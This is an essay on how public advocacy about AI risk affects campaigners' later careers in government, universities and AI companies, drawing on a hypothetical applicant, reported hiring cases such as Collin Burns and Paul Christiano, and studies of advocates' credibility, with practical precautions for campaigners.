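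### Whether one person can do both

An organisation can do both kinds of work more easily than a person can, because one team can meet officials while another runs the campaign. If a poll shows support for a new rule, the insiders can tell a nervous minister that adopting it is safe. They can also tell the campaigners which committee will vote next month, if that isn't confidential. The two teams need to agree on what the organisation believes, since an official will soon notice if the private memo and the press release describe the danger differently.

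One person can do both insider and outsider advocacy if the two audiences don't overlap much. Someone could easily advise a city government on buying AI software and also speak at rallies about superintelligence. It is far harder to protest outside a company and then persuade its safety team to share unpublished test results.

Doing insider and outsider work one after the other is more realistic than doing both at once. Someone who hasn't decided should probably begin with insider work, because insiders can go public at any time, while campaigners who later want insider roles can't take back what they have said publicly. The danger is that insiders keep putting off speaking out so they don't lose access to the next meeting. It helps to decide in advance what would be serious enough to justify giving up that access, such as a company releasing a model that failed its own safety test.

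People with a reputation of their own can go the other way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares long treated persuading the general public as a distraction, but they later turned to public outreach and published a book with a very blunt title. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders in Berkeley. Sanders presumably wanted to meet them because of their public statements. A young person whose only public record is a few angry posts is unlikely to get such a meeting.

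## What a public advocacy record does to later policy and research careers

Few people who campaign about AI risk will do it until they retire. Grants run out, bills pass or fail, and campaigners apply for jobs in government, at universities and at AI companies. These employers will probably search for their names.

A person's advocacy record consists of the public statements, signatures, protests and past employers that a later employer can find. Nobody seems to have measured how such a record affects the careers of people who campaigned on AI risk. The known cases, and a few experiments on related questions, suggest that party loyalties and former employers hurt job prospects more than signing an open letter does. The effect also depends heavily on who is hiring.

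### From a search result to a decision

An employer will reject an applicant over a public advocacy record only if it finds the record, draws an unfavorable conclusion from it, and cares enough to choose someone else. A record can also help an applicant if the employer likes what it finds.

Open letters list their signatories, often with job titles, and articles carry bylines, so both are easy to find. 80,000 Hours warns people who want jobs in government or Congress to expect scrutiny of their social media. Attending a protest may leave no record unless a photographer or reporter was there. A university may never hear about an arrest, but applicants for an American security clearance must report arrests in the past seven years, even if prosecutors dropped the case.

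Private advocacy can become public too. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people in the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups set up by the founder of eBay. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Six months later Politico described the email in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND said Alstott had wanted secrecy because the draft wasn't final. That may well be true, but some readers probably concluded he had something to hide.

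The employer then has to interpret the record, and two reasonable people can read the same item in opposite ways.

| Part of the record | A wary employer may see | A friendly employer may see |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on an open letter | someone who goes along with a crowd | someone who will put their name to a view |
| Article | a fixed position, or an attack on an ally | knowledge and clear writing |
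| Protest | poor judgement, future embarrassment | commitment and organising skill |
| Arrest | disregard for rules | courage, though few employers will see it that way |
| Funder | divided loyalty | approval from a demanding donor |
| Former employer | divided loyalty, or the wrong side in a feud | expertise and contacts |

A signature on a public statement is usually the least informative item in an applicant's advocacy record, because the applicant didn't write the text and may have spent two minutes on it. An article gives an employer far more to judge, and its quality can determine whether the applicant gets an interview.

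The decision also depends on the other candidates. A manager with 20 good applicants can drop one over a slight doubt, whereas a manager who has found only one person able to run a difficult test will put up with a lot. A minister's adviser or a company's lawyers can also block the manager's choice.

### One campaigner, four applications

Ruth is a hypothetical campaigner with British and American passports and a doctorate in machine learning. After a year at Anthropic, she spent two years at a campaigning group whose largest donor was Coefficient Giving. She signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and spoke at a protest outside an AI company. She wrote ten articles, and in one she called a Republican senator a coward. Police arrested her at a second protest for blocking a doorway and released her without charge.

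Ruth applies first to the office of a Democratic member of Congress. The Congressional Accountability Act forbids congressional offices to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and disability, but it expressly lets them consider an applicant's party and political compatibility. An office can therefore legally reject or hire Ruth because of her article about the senator. A Democratic office may like the article, but a chief of staff who needs that senator's vote on a bill will not. Most Republican offices would reject her because of it. Her other nine articles will help if they show that she can explain a bill in two pages. Many jobs in a member's own office don't need a security clearance, so she may never have to fill in a form about the arrest.

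Her second application is for a policy post in the British government department that runs the AI Security Institute. The civil service has to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition, and its code requires officials to serve governments of different parties equally well. The code covers what Ruth does once she is an official and doesn't bar former campaigners, but her interviewers can ask how she would advise a minister who has already decided against a pause. She needs an answer that someone who disagreed with her would believe, ideally an example of when she carried out a decision she had opposed.

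If the post is senior, or in the grades just below, she will also have to stop writing articles like those ten. Officials at that level may not take part in national political activity, which includes publishing their views on matters of national political controversy. Her arrest should matter less than she fears. The basic check on new civil servants looks for unspent convictions, and an arrest without charge isn't a conviction. Deeper vetting covers more of her past, including any involvement in terrorism, sabotage or attempts to undermine parliamentary democracy. Sitting in a doorway is much less serious than any of these, but she could lose the clearance if she lies about it on the form.

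Ruth then applies for a lectureship. In England, the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 requires universities to take reasonable steps to ensure that applicants for academic posts aren't disadvantaged for voicing controversial opinions within the law. Her bigger problem is that she hasn't published a paper for two years. The panel can legitimately reject her for that, and if one member also dislikes her politics, she will probably never know. Her campaign work may help a little, because the British system for grading university research gives credit for effects on public policy. However, the effects must come from research, and ten newspaper articles don't count as research.

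Her last application is for a research post at a frontier AI company. Companies have no duty of impartiality and can reject people for many reasons that would be improper in the civil service. California law stops employers from forbidding staff to take part in politics, but a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that politics was the reason. Ruth's year at Anthropic and her performance on the technical tests will probably matter most. A safety team's leader might like that she gave up a good salary to campaign. The company's security and communications staff will want to know whether she would leak a worrying test result or tell a podcast audience that the whole industry should shut down.

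Ruth should expect questions from her old colleagues as well. If she spent two years telling people not to work for these companies, she will need to explain why she now wants to, and some of her friends from the protests may not accept the explanation.

### Collin Burns and the wrong former employer

Ruth's year at Anthropic would help her at a university, but it might have hurt her more than anything else in her record if she had applied to the US Commerce Department in the spring of 2026. 80,000 Hours lists a past job at a frontier AI company among the credible signs of expertise that help advocates. Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic when the department chose him to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the government, and he lost the post within days.

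Accounts of what happened to Burns differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department chose somebody else while Burns was still going through onboarding. A department official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a note at the end records that the wording has changed. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, relaying a Washington Post report, says that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

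Anthropic was in a serious dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. According to Mitchell, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model anyway.

None of these accounts mentions anything Burns had signed, written or campaigned for. If the Post is right, he lost the job because of an employer's quarrel in which he may have had no part. Someone who had avoided all public advocacy to protect a government career would have been in just as much trouble.

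His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term, so his record posed little political risk with that administration. Fall resigned three months later, as the Commerce Department confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Paul Christiano and the number in the headline

Two years earlier, under President Biden, the same institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the US AI Safety Institute. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano its head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

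Before the announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* had reported outrage among NIST employees. They feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism and with longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future, would damage the institute's objectivity. Their objection was about divided loyalty, and it was based more on his associations than on any campaigning. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists responded that Biden's executive order gave the institute tasks, such as studying chemical and biological dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified".

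The revolt may have been smaller than the headline suggested. In the forum discussion *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*, one reader doubted that VentureBeat's anonymous sources even worked at NIST, and another replied that a threat to resign is fairly concrete. Christiano still got the job. VentureBeat reported that the choice was said to have come directly from Raimondo, who as a cabinet secretary could overrule staff objections.

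Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had no such protector, or none who prevailed. The two cases suggest that for senior government posts, the support of whoever is in charge matters more than the exact contents of the record. This makes planning hard, because an election can replace the person in charge.

Christiano's public statements still affected how the press introduced him. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him a "doomer" in its headline and opened with his past estimate of a 50 percent chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity, rather than with any of his many technical achievements. People who publish a probability of extinction can expect to see it beside their name for years, so it is safer to publish one they can defend without the surrounding explanation.

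### The Horizon fellows and their funder

Politico's 2023 story covered people much earlier in their careers. It reported that the Horizon Institute was using Open Philanthropy's money to pay more than a dozen fellows, several of them in Senate offices. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work for Congress or federal agencies.

The article presented the fellows' funder as evidence of divided loyalty. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that fellows shouldn't draft laws on subjects where their backers have policy interests or could profit. One fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted full disclosure of the fellows' origins, and asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying foreign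 policy staff through another foundation. OpenAI's complaint about a Tarbell fellow, which Semafor uncovered two years later, was also about the source of funding.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI, and didn't send fellows to particular offices. Politico had found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. It doesn't prove that Horizon screened anyone, but the fellows now had to explain wording they hadn't written.

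The legislators' offices mostly defended their fellows. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and for Senator Martin Heinrich said the senators made their own decisions, and Heinrich's added that senior staff supervised his fellow. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full time. Nobody quoted in the article said they would end a fellowship.

Later evidence also suggests that the story did limited damage. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* is no friendlier than Politico's story, but it counts nine fellows placed with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones. It reports that many fellows get permanent offers from their host or elsewhere in government. A source close to Horizon told the paper that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and several have published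 essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. If an interviewer asks about the funder, a fellow who has written such an essay can answer quickly by pointing to the essay.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* goes further and says that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge advises donors and uses the page to argue for giving Horizon more money. The figure also leaves out anyone who quit the programme, and policy work includes jobs at think tanks that share the funder's concerns. Still, the figure would be hard to explain if the Politico story had made these people unemployable in Washington.

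Horizon fellows aren't ex-campaigners, though. They had a funder with known views, as Ruth did, but usually nothing else from her record. All these cases also share a weakness as evidence, because they involve people who got close enough to a job for a journalist to notice. If a chief of staff rejects an applicant after spending ten minutes on their old posts, nobody writes an article about it, and the applicant may never find out why.

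### Yoshua Bengio's signatures

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That May he also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, the British government chose him to chair what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence backed by about 30 countries. The chair has to seem fair to governments that disagree with one another, so this is probably one of the jobs for which having signed such letters would count most against a candidate.

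Bengio won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 2018, five years before he signed. A government that rejected him for his opinions would have had to explain why it preferred somebody less distinguished. 80,000 Hours names him and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as experts who speak up for AI safety alongside their research. Both were recognised experts before they became known as advocates. Bengio's career therefore doesn't show whether the same two signatures would harm a recent graduate, who has no such prize.

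### What experiments have found

In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues published an experiment on whether scientists lose credibility by advocating. They showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by an invented climate scientist, in six versions ranging from a description of a new finding to a call for a particular policy. The scientist's credibility fell only in the version where he called for more nuclear power stations, and was about the same in the other five.

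This is mostly good news for people who speak in public. The scientist could urge action without losing trust, but he lost trust when he made one specific demand, perhaps because many people disliked it or didn't expect it from him. The effect on trust may therefore differ between an AI researcher who calls for incident reports and one who calls for a ban. The participants were also members of the public judging a stranger, and none had to decide whether to work with him.

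Floyd Zhang's 2023 study tested a more partisan kind of advocacy, the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. Zhang told a random half of his participants about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less than those who didn't, and fewer of them asked for its articles on vaccines when Zhang offered them. They also trusted scientists in general less, including those who had endorsed nobody. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose.

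Only one of these experiments measured hiring. For a study published in 2015, Karen Gift and Thomas Gift sent about 1,200 made-up résumés to employers in two American counties, one very liberal and one very conservative. Some résumés listed work for a party organisation and others showed no political affiliation. Applicants from the locally unpopular party got fewer replies than those with no affiliation, while applicants from the locally popular party did not get significantly more.

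This suggests that Ruth's insult to a Republican senator could lose her more replies from conservative employers than it would gain her from liberal ones. But Gift and Gift tested ordinary jobs, where politics has nothing to do with the work. A congressional office wants people from its own party, so Ruth might gain a lot in a Democratic one. The experiment is more than ten years old, and Americans' feelings about the other party haven't obviously softened since.

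None of the three studies tested a record of campaigning about AI, which is a less partisan subject than Trump or Biden. In a Washington Post poll cited by 80,000 Hours, 51 percent of voters trusted neither party on AI, while 19 percent trusted the Democrats and 18 percent the Republicans. For now, an employer who finds Ruth's signature on a letter about AI can't easily guess how she votes. If one party adopted AI safety as its own cause, her old signature would suggest a party allegiance that it didn't suggest when she signed.

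### After 1,100 employees signed

In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (October 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also joined public campaigns to influence policy.

An employer can treat a handful of signatories as eccentric, but it is hard to avoid hiring signatories when more than a thousand people from the industry have signed. An AI company that refused to consider any of them would give up a large pool of experienced researchers to its competitors. A later employer therefore learns less about someone from their signature on such a letter than from one on a short list, and signing it probably does less harm to their career.

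It is too early to know whether signing harmed anyone. Any effects would appear over several years, as the signatories apply for promotions and new jobs. They also signed from a strong position, since their skills are rare and most already had well-paid work. A student who organises a letter with 12 names has much less protection. AI companies can't easily shun 1,100 people, but a government department hiring one director can still reject any of them.

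Staying silent also has disadvantages, which are easy to overlook because they don't show up in a search. A researcher who has never published an opinion gives a policy employer only a CV to judge. 80,000 Hours reports experts' advice that people can demonstrate their skills through a thoughtful presence on Twitter, articles on Substack, or media coverage they have won for AI safety. A candidate with no public record may lose out to someone with a modest one when applying for an advocacy job or a post with a sympathetic legislator.

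Silence also misleads other people. Officials who hear no alarm from company staff may conclude that the staff aren't alarmed, as Leahy and Gabe complained. The effect is stronger when staff give interviews without voicing their alarm. Large companies usually expect staff to get permission before speaking to journalists, and someone who calls the AI race reckless in an interview may not get it again. That is a much smaller penalty than losing a job, but if researchers avoid it by sounding calmer than they are, listeners will take the calm for their professional opinion.

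Public campaigners may lose grants as well as jobs if Holly Elmore of PauseAI US is right. A comment on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA* reports her claim that many effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for a pause, because they fear losing influence with AI companies. Elmore runs a group that wants such funding, so she isn't a neutral source.

For a researcher with a secure job and rare skills, signing a carefully written letter now seems a small risk compared with helping to create a false impression of calm. Someone three months away from a vetting interview or a possible political appointment has a better excuse to wait, though it gets weaker each time they use it again.

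### Whether it is easier to leave government than to enter it

80,000 Hours gives no figures for its claim that it is easier to move from government into advocacy than the other way.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode have both hired people from legislatures, but their staff lists include only people who moved into advocacy. Nobody has counted the people who left advocacy for jobs in places like a senator's office or a ministry.

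Counting moves in each direction can also mislead, because the two groups differ in size. Suppose that in one year ten of the 10,000 government staff who could do this work move into advocacy, and five of 100 campaigners move into government. Twice as many people have moved out of government as into it, but one campaigner in 20 has switched, compared with one official in 1,000, so campaigners were 50 times as likely to move. Even those rates wouldn't show which move is easier without also counting the people who applied and failed.

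For some posts, there are better reasons to believe that moving from advocacy into government is harder than moving the other way. Advocacy groups pay for knowledge of how a legislature works, which former officials already have. A civil service panel has to ask whether a campaigner can be impartial, while advocacy groups have no such concern about former officials. Agencies whose staff need security clearances also take longer to hire people and look further into their past.

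The claim is much more doubtful for political offices. A legislator who wants to pass an AI bill may prefer somebody who has just spent two years trying to pass one, and American law lets the office hire on that basis. Early government service can also count against someone. An official who helped write Biden's executive order on AI would have had a hard time getting an appointment from President Trump, who rescinded it.

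80,000 Hours is probably right about the civil service and agencies, but may be wrong about the staff of friendly legislators. The advice to start in government is still sensible for people who have a real choice. People who have already campaigned haven't necessarily missed their chance to work there.

### Precautions that cost little

The most damaging part of Ruth's record is that she called the senator a coward. Readers learned nothing about the senator's amendment from the insult, and it will come up in searches for her name for years. Campaigners can avoid this without softening their views on AI. Ruth could have written that the amendment would let companies hide accidents, and shown which clause would do it. A Republican office could read that without taking offence, because it criticises a decision.

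Before signing a letter, it helps to imagine an interviewer reading its most extreme sentence aloud and asking the signatory to defend it. A signatory who could not defend it can publish a short statement of their own views. A dated note of the reasons for signing is also useful, since few people can reconstruct them five years later.

Mistakes do less harm when the correction is easy to find. A press officer might write in a press release that a company has broken its founding charter when it has only revised its usage policy, which is far less serious. The worst response is to change the web page quietly, since someone may have kept a copy. If the officer instead posts a dated correction on the same page and notifies every reporter who received the original, a later employer can see how they respond to errors, which for many jobs is more useful to know than whether they ever made one.

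Deleting old posts offers little protection, because other people keep copies. Politico, for example, found the wording that had disappeared from Horizon's website. Removing a tasteless joke is reasonable, but an applicant who then denies having made it gives employers a reason to question their honesty.

Applicants should raise the parts of their record that might worry an employer early, before the employer finds them. If the Washington Post's account is right, the White House noticed Burns's time at Anthropic only after the department had chosen him, when the discovery could do the most damage. Ruth could mention her year at Anthropic and her group's main donor in her first conversation with a hiring manager, and say whether she still owns shares in the company or hopes for another grant. Some managers will reject her at that point, but that is better for her than being rejected after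 she has resigned from another job.

People who may want a security clearance should talk to a lawyer before they join a protest where arrests are likely. If police arrest them, they should keep the paperwork and answer every later form truthfully. Campaigners should also stay well away from anyone who talks about violence, since employers may not check who belonged to which group.

The last precaution is to keep producing work unrelated to the campaign's slogan. Ruth could have spent one day a week on a technical paper, which would have filled the gap that probably lost her the lectureship, or written a neutral briefing on two competing bills. She could also have asked someone who had opposed her on a bill but found her fair to act as a referee. A civil service panel would learn more from that person than from three of her allies.
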